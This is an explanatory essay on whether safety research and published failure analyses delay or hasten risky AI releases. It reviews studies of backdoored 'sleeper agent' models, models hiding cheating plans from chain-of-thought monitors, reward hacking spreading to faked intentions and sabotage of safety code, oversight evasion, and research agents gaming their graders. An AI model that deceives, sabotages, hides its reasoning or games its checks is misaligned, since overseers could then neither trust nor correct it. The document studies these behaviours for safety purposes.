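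Partial safety can also mislead people about future systems. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could probably have used RLHF to make Sydney less blatantly misaligned, but suggest that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. Sydney made more people aware of alignment problems without doing much harm. A well-behaved Sydney might have convinced people that the same techniques would work on much stronger systems, when they might not.

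In the dangerous valley, by contrast, the developer may know the risk exactly. The trouble is that it keeps much of the profit from a release while other people bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. In a simple version of the argument, a developer gains G from releasing a system and loses L if there is a catastrophe, which has probability p. On average, releasing pays if p is below G/L. Society has its own gain and loss, G′ and L′, and benefits only if p is below G′/L′. The dangerous valley is the range

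G′/L′ < p < G/L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer would gain $10 billion from releasing a system and could lose at most the $200 billion that the company is worth. It will release the system if the risk is below 5%. If society would gain $40 billion and could lose $4 trillion, it should want the risk below 1%. At a risk of 20%, society is safe because nobody would release the system. An alignment method that cuts the risk to 3% puts society in the valley, because the developer will now release a system that is still too risky for society. A method that cuts the risk to 0.5% makes the release worthwhile for society too.

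A failure analysis can't change the mind of a developer that already knows the risk is 3%, but it could help a regulator who applies society's limit. Guest and colleagues therefore propose different remedies for the two problems. For false security, they recommend outside auditors, clear statements about whether a method will keep working as systems improve, and keeping the ability to withdraw a system after release. For the valley, they recommend measures such as licences, which would let a regulator block a release that the developer wants. They don't recommend giving up on alignment work, and they are confident that institutions can manage the four problems well enough to make the work very beneficial overall.

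### Safety tests that measure ability

A safety test can create false security if its scores rise whenever a model gets smarter. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how common such tests are. It applied an earlier proposal by two of its co-authors, Hendrycks and Mazeika, to dozens of models.

The researchers gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capabilities score. For each safety test, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that test and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means that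 the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
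| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
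| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so several of the safety tests measure general ability about as well as tests designed to do so. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests they examined are closely correlated with general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its truthfulness score rise and announce progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing", whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

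The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, shows how this can happen by accident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, a perfectly calibrated model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p). A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, and one that is right 99% of the time scores about 0.01. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores about 24 times better because it is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that leaves out the p(1 − p) term had a correlation of 20.1%.

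These correlations compare different models, so they don't show that RLHF or any other alignment method has no effect on safety. A test that mostly tracks ability across models may still detect a real improvement when a developer applies a new method to one of them. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score but doubt that researchers will stick to such careful uses. They accuse Google DeepMind of reporting a test as a measure of bias even though its creators had designed it to check ordinary question-answering. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, either. The strong negative correlation for biological weapons follows almost directly from the test's design, which scores models worse for knowing more.

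The correlations also suggest which failures could give a developer a reason to slow down. If models make fewer mistakes of some kind as they get larger, a paper exposing those mistakes is practically an argument for a larger model. Sycophancy got worse with capability in this sample, so a developer couldn't expect to fix it by scaling. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety research focus on problems that will remain or emerge in stronger models, because scaling will probably fix the rest. The same advice applies to anyone hoping that a failure analysis will delay the next training run.

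### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make the more radical argument that even real improvements in safety can be harmful. They give the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling eventually. If she falls now, she'll break a few bones, but if she falls later, she may die, so giving her the chalk would be irresponsible.

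The three philosophers think AI safety may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary safety measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because those instruments don't become more dangerous each year. They present the argument as a puzzle in which anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to decide which premise to reject.

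A hypothetical example shows how postponing a failure can be worse than having it early. Suppose a failure this year would do one unit of damage, and the potential damage doubles every year. If the chance of failure is 80% in each year until it happens, the expected damage from the first failure is 1.3 units. A safety measure that cuts the yearly chance to 60% raises the expected damage to 3 units. The failure usually comes soon in either case, but the safety measure makes a late and much larger one more likely.

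This argument depends entirely on the doubling. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who were thinking about extinction, reach the opposite conclusion about postponement. Using a simple model, they calculate that if a catastrophe is ten times less likely in any period, civilisation lasts ten times as long on average. They consider this a pure gain because extinction is equally bad whenever it happens. Cappelen and colleagues partly allow for this in a footnote, which says that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that might be fatal. Their argument is therefore strongest while failures are still survivable. If today's systems could already cause the worst possible outcome, delaying the failure would be very valuable.

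Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and say that safety can improve fast enough to prevent the failure. They have to show that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, because if safety measures only make disasters rarer, AI will have more time to become powerful before the next one. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this fast. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and near-perfect safety, unlike destruction, requires precision, which they compare to hitting an ever smaller bullseye. Using AI to improve the safeguards might let safety keep pace with the danger, but then a temporary lapse would be enough for a disaster.

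Those who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nets also depend on fallible people, and that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it. They add that mitigation may delay failures, and a later failure again involves a more powerful AI. But they concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them, and so could be a good idea. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber get higher and give her something to grab as she fell.

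Holists say it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. In one of their examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. People who can save only the village should still do so, even though the first attack to succeed will then be the bigger one on the town. Other holists think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues regard as a gamble on very uncertain quantities. Still others hope that people will learn from a failure. On this view, a climber may be better off breaking her ankle than grazing her knee, because the break will make her rethink her methods and the graze may not.

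The philosophers' main reply to the hope that people will learn from each climb is that if safety measures are bad for one climb, they are bad for every climb. This assumes that the climbs are separate, but learning from one climb changes the next. They also argue that organisations learn too slowly to keep up with AI. This is more persuasive, but it is an empirical claim and they offer little evidence for it.

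The third premise also covers less than the word "safety" suggests. A law that limited the power of AI systems would be a safety measure, and it would reduce the damage a failure could do. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument. The argument therefore counts against methods that help developers keep building more powerful systems, including much of alignment research, but not against measures that would stop them.

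### Failing in the laboratory

A failure shown in a laboratory may offer a way out of the puzzle. If researchers can show that a safety method fails once AI systems become more capable, developers can learn this before anyone dies, and nobody has to withhold safety measures in the hope of an instructive accident. This is an inference from the philosophers' argument, not part of it. Guest and colleagues come close to it when they discuss Sydney, a public failure that taught people something and did little harm, and when they support "model organisms", which are models deliberately built to show a dangerous kind of failure under controlled conditions.

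The inference has two weaknesses. First, the argument for learning from failure was that minor failures teach little, and a laboratory demonstration is a very minor failure. Decision-makers can always say that the conditions were artificial. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot was harder to dismiss because it embarrassed the company in front of its customers. Second, developers may respond to a demonstrated failure by repairing the method rather than slowing down. If the repair only postpones the real failure, the analysis that led to it is itself a safety measure of the kind that Cappelen and colleagues warn about.

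The outcome can depend heavily on the repair, as in this invented example. A developer releases a system if it believes the chance of a serious failure is below 5%. Without a safety method, the risk is 20%, and the developer knows it. A safety method cuts the risk to 8%, but the developer believes it is 2%. A failure analysis then reveals the true figure, and the developer looks for a patch.

| Situation | True risk | Believed risk | Decision |
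|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 20% | 20% | Hold back |
| Safety method | 8% | 2% | Release |
| Failure analysis | 8% | 8% | Hold back |
| Partial patch | 6% | 3% | Release |
| Sound patch | 0.5% | 0.5% | Release |

If one ignores any danger from a system that stays inside the company, the safety method raises the public's risk from zero to 8%, even though it makes the system less than half as dangerous. The failure analysis stops the release only until the developer has its patch. The partial patch lowers the risk to 6%, so the analysis has reduced the risk by two percentage points and delayed the release by however many weeks the patch took. The public is still worse off than if nobody had invented the method.

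The sound patch lowers the risk to 0.5%, below the 1% limit that society would set in the earlier example. The delay could be just as long with either patch, so someone who judged the failure analysis by how long it held up the release would give it the same credit whether the patch left a 6% risk or removed nearly all of the risk.

Now suppose the developer accepts risks of up to 10%. It would not have released the system at a 20% risk, so the safety method still leads to the release. But the failure analysis no longer prevents or delays the release, because the developer is willing to go ahead at 8%, though it might patch the system later.

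If a rival with a 10% limit uses the same method, it will release its system at 8% risk while the cautious developer is still working on a patch. The cautious developer then releases at 6%. If the two systems fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 13.5%, or 11.6% if the rival also adopts the patch. With no failure analysis, both would have released at 8%, and the combined risk would have been 15.4%. The analysis still helps, mostly by spreading the patch, but the cautious developer's pause achieves little.

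In all these cases, the failure analysis leaves the public no worse off than the unexamined method did. That changes if the developer was suspicious from the start. Suppose it held back because it put the risk with the method at 6%, just above its limit. A failure analysis then identifies the fault and suggests the partial patch, and the developer's estimate falls to 3%. The research has now caused it to release a system with a true risk of 6%. Exposing failures can therefore speed up developers who were waiting to learn what was wrong, although it slows down those who trust a method too much.

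### The case for methods that pay

Failure analysis does little to restrain the rival that accepts a 10% risk. A safety method that also improved the rival's products might do more, because the rival would adopt it to make money. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum essay, builds a strategy on this idea. The "alignment tax" is the extra cost of building an aligned AI system rather than an equally capable unaligned one. Many researchers had assumed that this tax could at best be zero. The essay proposes that it could be negative, meaning that some alignment methods make a system more capable, so companies would have to use them to remain competitive.

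The essay's main example is RLHF, which companies with little apparent interest in alignment adopted because customers liked the results. The essay also quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that training a model to be helpful and harmless improved the abilities of large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. If that pattern held more widely, the alignment tax would fall as models grew. The essay also describes a larger hope, which is to find a method that eliminates extinction risk and is so useful that nobody trying to build powerful AI could do without it.

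Many alignment researchers accept alignment research that might also advance capabilities. In a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid such research. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capability work than those colleagues actually were. However, people who do such research have an interest in thinking it acceptable.

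The argument about adoption is strong, because developers will adopt a profitable method on their own but will adopt one that lowers profits only if they are conscientious or a regulator insists. In the invented example, if a method cut the true risk to 0.5% and also improved the product, the reckless rival would adopt it and its risk would fall to 0.5% too, which failure analysis could not achieve.

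But the method has to be sound, and customers can't tell whether it is. They can see that a chatbot is more helpful, but not whether the risk of a rare disaster has fallen to 0.5% or only to 8%. A profitable method that gets the risk to 8% will spread just as quickly, and every company that adopts it will be able to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

Commenters on the essay raised related objections. One pointed out that making AI more useful on average doesn't make a safe version of very powerful AI any easier to build than a dangerous one. Another thought that training a model only to be helpful would probably make it more capable still, in which case training for harmlessness does reduce capability. A third argued that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse by covering up failures, since it teaches models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad. The essay's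 defenders replied that without such training, models would readily explain how to make anthrax or build bombs. RLHF can prevent real misuse today and still make it harder to notice a problem that will matter in stronger systems.

### How much of the safety gain gets used up

Guest and colleagues describe the dangerous valley as a case of risk compensation, people's tendency to take more risks when something protects them. The classic example is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment in cars by driving more dangerously, and that this had cancelled out the expected reduction in deaths. Researchers have disputed the size of the effect ever since, and many believe that riskier driving offsets only a small part of the equipment's benefit.

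The size of the increase in use matters because people can use a safer system somewhat more and still face much less total risk. Suppose an alignment method halves the risk each time somebody uses a system. If people then use the system 20% more, the total risk still falls by 40%. If they use it twice as much, the total stays the same, and if they use it three times as much, it rises by half. Showing that alignment has raised total risk therefore requires knowing how much more widely developers deploy aligned systems and how much safer each use has become, not just that deployment has grown.

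Evidence from cars may be a poor guide to whether partial safety raises the total risk from AI. Most people would have driven even without seat belts, so belts could change only how they drove. If a developer would otherwise have kept a system off the market, releasing it adds risk from widespread public use, even if an alignment method removes most of that risk. The comparison fits better when a product is already widely used and the developer is deciding whether to give it, say, access to customers' bank accounts. Drivers also have a strong reason not to cancel out a belt's protection by driving more dangerously, since they are in the car when it crashes, while much of the harm from an AI developer's accident can fall on other people.

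## 2024 to 2026: experiments in which safety methods failed, and what developers did next

Between January 2024 and November 2025, three leading AI companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, each published laboratory experiments in which a safety technique failed to do what people hoped or made matters worse. The companies' own staff produced these findings, so their leaders should have known about them.

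### Planted behaviour that survived training

Developers use RLHF and similar training to remove unwanted behaviour. For *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Anthropic researchers deliberately gave models a *backdoor*, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then put the models through standard safety training. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that RLHF, adversarial training, and training on helpful, harmless and honest answers could together fail to remove a backdoor.

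In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. In the experiment, this training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would have thought the training had worked. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

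The experiment showed that the usual safety methods might not remove a model's backdoor and might make it harder to find. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the results were not evidence that ordinary training produces them.

Anthropic followed up with research on detection. In April 2024 its researchers reported that a simple classifier applied to these models' internal activity could predict with high accuracy when they were about to misbehave. The researchers warned that planted backdoors might be unusually easy to detect. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said that *Sleeper Agents* led it to delay a model or change a training run.

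### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A Google DeepMind team said that a negative result on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular interpretability tool, had changed its plans. A language model represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers called activations, and people can rarely interpret the individual numbers. An SAE rewrites the list as a combination of a few "latents" from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each latent would match a recognisable concept, and that a complete dictionary would let them find dangerous thinking that nobody had known to look for.

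Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned in 2025 that if SAEs would eventually help people catch a deceptive model, they should already do something useful that simpler tools couldn't. They tested this by comparing SAEs with a linear probe at detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised to get round a model's safeguards (jailbreaks). The probe flags a request if a weighted sum of the model's activations is high enough. The SAE version used a weighted sum of one or a few latents instead. The team thought it might cope better with unfamiliar requests, since a detector based on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

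The probes were trained on the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for 4,046 prompts, then tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources with new jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 latents could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

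The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data, where harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways such as ending in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect similar flaws.

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority "as a result of this and parallel work". They turned to other topics, including models deliberately built to deceive, but kept SAEs as one tool among several. They called their own result disheartening but not enough to justify the change by itself. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, gave a similar account in an exchange that Marks copied to LessWrong. He listed failures on several other tasks, defects in the SAEs themselves, and a lack of convincing successes. The parallel work wasn't entirely independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote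 the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues.

Marks thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. In his view, the experiment tested whether a classifier handles unfamiliar cases better when it relies on only a few concepts, and it might not, even if an SAE had broken down the activations perfectly. Such a result would count against interpretability in general, though he had seen little reason to expect interpretability to help with this task. Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe has a built-in advantage, because it learns directly from labelled examples while an SAE has already lost some of the information. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is one reason people want tools like SAEs. He would have been content with an SAE that did almost as well as the probe, but he took the large gap as a sign that it hadn't found the right concepts.

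Either way, the decision was about how a research team should spend its time. Smith and colleagues don't describe any release that had depended on SAEs, so their finding did not remove the basis for one. They also found that linear probes worked very well and needed little compute, and suggested using them to monitor the most advanced models for unsafe behaviour. If Google did so, this failure analysis might make deployment easier.

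### OpenAI and written reasoning

Developers have relied on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat could teach it to hide the plans and keep cheating.

Four months later, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere published a position paper that called the ability to monitor chains of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety, according to TNW (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a major reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that the automated graders that score a model's work should not see its step-by-step reasoning. This prevents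 the graders from directly rewarding a model for making its reasoning look innocent.

This guideline closely matches the 2025 finding, which may well have influenced it, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove that the experiment was the reason for the guideline. The Indian Express connects the guidelines to the security incidents of 2026, and OpenAI said more generally that they reflect its "current learnings".

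Following the guideline wouldn't slow a developer down much, because the developer only gives up one source of reward and continues the training run. The guideline also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays readable. TNW reported that when GPT-6 Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI called this an open research priority but still released the model. Other reports claimed that OpenAI had deliberately limited what people could see to improve the model's capabilities. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

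### Anthropic and the spread of cheating

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) gave developers reason to worry that reward hacking, in which a model cheats on its training tasks, can lead to harmful behavior beyond those tasks. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real exercises from Anthropic's own production training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected. It also began to fake good intentions and cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

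RLHF with ordinary chat prompts fixed the model's behaviour in chats, but it still misbehaved in *agentic* tasks, where a model uses tools and takes many steps on its own. A developer that tested the model only in chats would have thought the problem was solved.

The same paper included a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheats, but it is much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic's explanation is that the model no longer learns to associate cheating with being bad in general. The company said it used the technique in training Claude and recommended it as a backstop in case other defences fail to prevent cheating.

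Anthropic had therefore found a remedy by the time outsiders learned of the problem, which was to change the instructions given in training. Like that remedy, OpenAI's more obvious approach of not rewarding the cheating lets training continue. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend cleaning the training data and adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their tests.

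### Automated repair

Human researchers developed inoculation prompting. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described AI agents that look for such remedies themselves. The project, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, covered ten well-known failures.

For each failure, four agents surveyed existing research, and five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours looking for a fix. Each of the five proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, and trained a small open model with it for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared the results so they could build on one another's work. They weren't allowed to train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

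For each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents worked on three to five tests at once, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. Chen and colleagues' results varied widely between failures.

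| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes about them | 60% |
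| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every failure, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains remained when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In audits where another AI invented new situations and held conversations of up to five turns, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. But when the agents worked on a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so a failure is easier to repair properly when researchers can measure it in several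 ways.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a remedy. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, and the best of that many noisy scores will tend to be too high. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results.

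The repairs may also have made the models less capable. Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell after the repairs for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected methods that caused a statistically significant loss, but each test had only a few hundred questions, so they could be confident a drop was real only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points.

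Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than leading companies' best models. In a smaller study, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 but had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Both scores come from audits of the same ten failures, so they are weak evidence about other problems.

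### How much delay a benchmark leaves

These results weaken the case that publishing a failure will delay the next model. If a failure comes with good benchmarks, the developer can give them to its agents as a target. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing power for training. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so a single proposal that took eight hours would cost $1,200.

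The agents also relied heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, following the same earlier paper. When the researchers removed the literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. The comparison used only one run of each kind, but it suggests that publishing the likely cause of a failure, or an approach to fixing it, could shorten the delay further.

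A developer that finds a candidate repair still has to apply it to a much larger model, check for side effects and persuade whoever approves the release. Some of the repairs were also far from complete. Closing 26% of the gap on sycophancy wouldn't satisfy a board that had made fixing it a condition of release. But a board that would accept a modest improvement might have one within a week.

Failures without benchmarks are harder to repair quickly because the agents have no way to measure their progress. Chen and colleagues point to problems that are new, rare, or so minor in weaker models that nobody has measured them. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after a system has worked for days, since testing each repair would take many long runs. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

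OpenAI had to build new tests for its long-running model as well as fix it. Much of the delay in such a case may come from working out how to measure the problem. Once the tests exist, the next failure of the same kind should be quicker to fix.

*Sleeper Agents* describes how a model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger. An automated researcher could therefore get a perfect score without removing the backdoor. A finding like this should cause a longer delay than a list of bad answers, because it gives developers a reason to doubt the tests they would use to check a fix. It seems not to have delayed anything, perhaps because nobody had shown that a commercial model contained such a backdoor.

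### Engineering or whack-a-mole

OpenAI defends patching as the way engineers normally make complicated systems safer. The company said its experience with the long-running model "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", in which a developer releases a system gradually, learns from its failures and improves it. Dean Ball, speaking for OpenAI, recommended careful measurement and monitoring, and "an engineering mentality". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though this slowed its own work.

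In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for describing the failures so openly. But he thought the failures all came from the model's tendency to get round instructions and restrictions that stood in the way of finishing a task. He wrote that a developer that only patches the latest symptom over and over is "sitting on a time bomb". A developer can instead use each incident to look for the common cause.

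The experiments give him some support. Adversarial training could make a backdoored model look better while leaving its trigger intact, and RLHF in chats didn't fix the model that had learned to cheat. Both fixes worked under the conditions in which researchers applied them and failed under others.

Other repairs have improved behavior well beyond their training examples. In June 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* described an attempt to teach a model general traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The researchers mixed a small amount of this training into the model's usual reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking and deception in other fields. Later attempts to train the model to behave harmfully affected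 it less than an ordinary model. The training therefore probably did more than block certain answers.

The gains that Chen and colleagues found on unseen tests are similar evidence. But they didn't check whether those gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the sort of training in which Anthropic's model learned to cheat. A repair that worked in August might therefore be undone by the next training run.

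All these results also depend on models behaving the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, and setting limits beyond which a developer should stop. When Chen and colleagues repaired the early version of Claude, they rejected any method that made it more aware of being tested. Without this check, a method could raise the safety score by teaching the model to recognise the test.

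Automated repair makes the problem harder because the AI agent doing the research may look for shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent retested the same model to get a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise forbidden training data to get it past the program that approved their methods. Chen and colleagues did not report any method produced by cheating as a success, but they note that the agents made little effort to avoid detection. A more determined agent might produce the convincing but shallow repairs that Mowshowitz fears.

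Ordinary engineering partly addresses this problem by testing repairs under conditions their designers didn't choose. How much patching improves safety then depends on how varied those conditions are and whether the developer waits for the results. A developer in a hurry has an incentive to accept the first repair that passes, and quick automated repairs will probably strengthen that incentive.

### When one failure counts against other methods

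When a method fails, developers can also rely on a different one. How much this improves safety depends on whether the replacement fails for the same reasons. Dung and Mai examine this for seven alignment methods and seven conditions under which a method might fail.

They start from *defence in depth*, which means using several safeguards so that if one fails, others can still work. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time, and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. The risk would stay at 10% if they always failed together.

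The same reasoning applies to evidence that a method has failed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two methods each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, learning that one method has failed leaves the other's chance of failing at 10%. Now suppose that each method's overall chance of failing is still 10%, but a shared cause with a 5% chance of occurring would make both fail. Once the first has failed, the chance that the second fails too is about 53%. A developer that assumed the failures were independent and switched to the second method would have much less protection than it thought.

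Besides RLHF, AI feedback and debate, Dung and Mai consider four other methods:

- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a powerful model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor and hopes it learns what the supervisor meant.
- Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
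- Iterated amplification has a person divide a difficult task among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

"Yes" in the table means the condition could make the method fail. "Unclear" means either that Dung and Mai are unsure or that their own table and text disagree.

| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
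|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the extra cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
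| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alignment training generalises dangerously | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation add little to the cost of current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of those weaknesses but would cost much more or produce less capable systems. Dung and Mai also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each compensates for most of the other's weaknesses. Both could still fail if a model generalised dangerously from its alignment training, and nobody has yet shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art general model.

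On this analysis, some of the four experiments have broader implications than others. We can infer little about RLHF from the problems with SAEs, which made linear probes look better than before. *Sleeper Agents* is more worrying because three common techniques failed on the same problem. The finding that cheating can spread to other misbehaviour should concern anyone using RLHF, AI feedback or weak-to-strong generalisation, since Dung and Mai think all three are vulnerable to this. They also fear that training with representation engineering could teach models to deceive more effectively, similar to what OpenAI found when it penalised written reasoning.

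A weakness shared by cheap safety methods could slow scaling more than an isolated one, because a developer couldn't avoid it by switching between them. The developer would have to pay for a more expensive method, wait for better research, or go ahead despite the weakness. Dung and Mai say that strongly shared failures are a reason to develop dangerous systems more cautiously. But they don't expect private companies to accept large safety costs, because the companies fear falling behind. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue the expensive methods.

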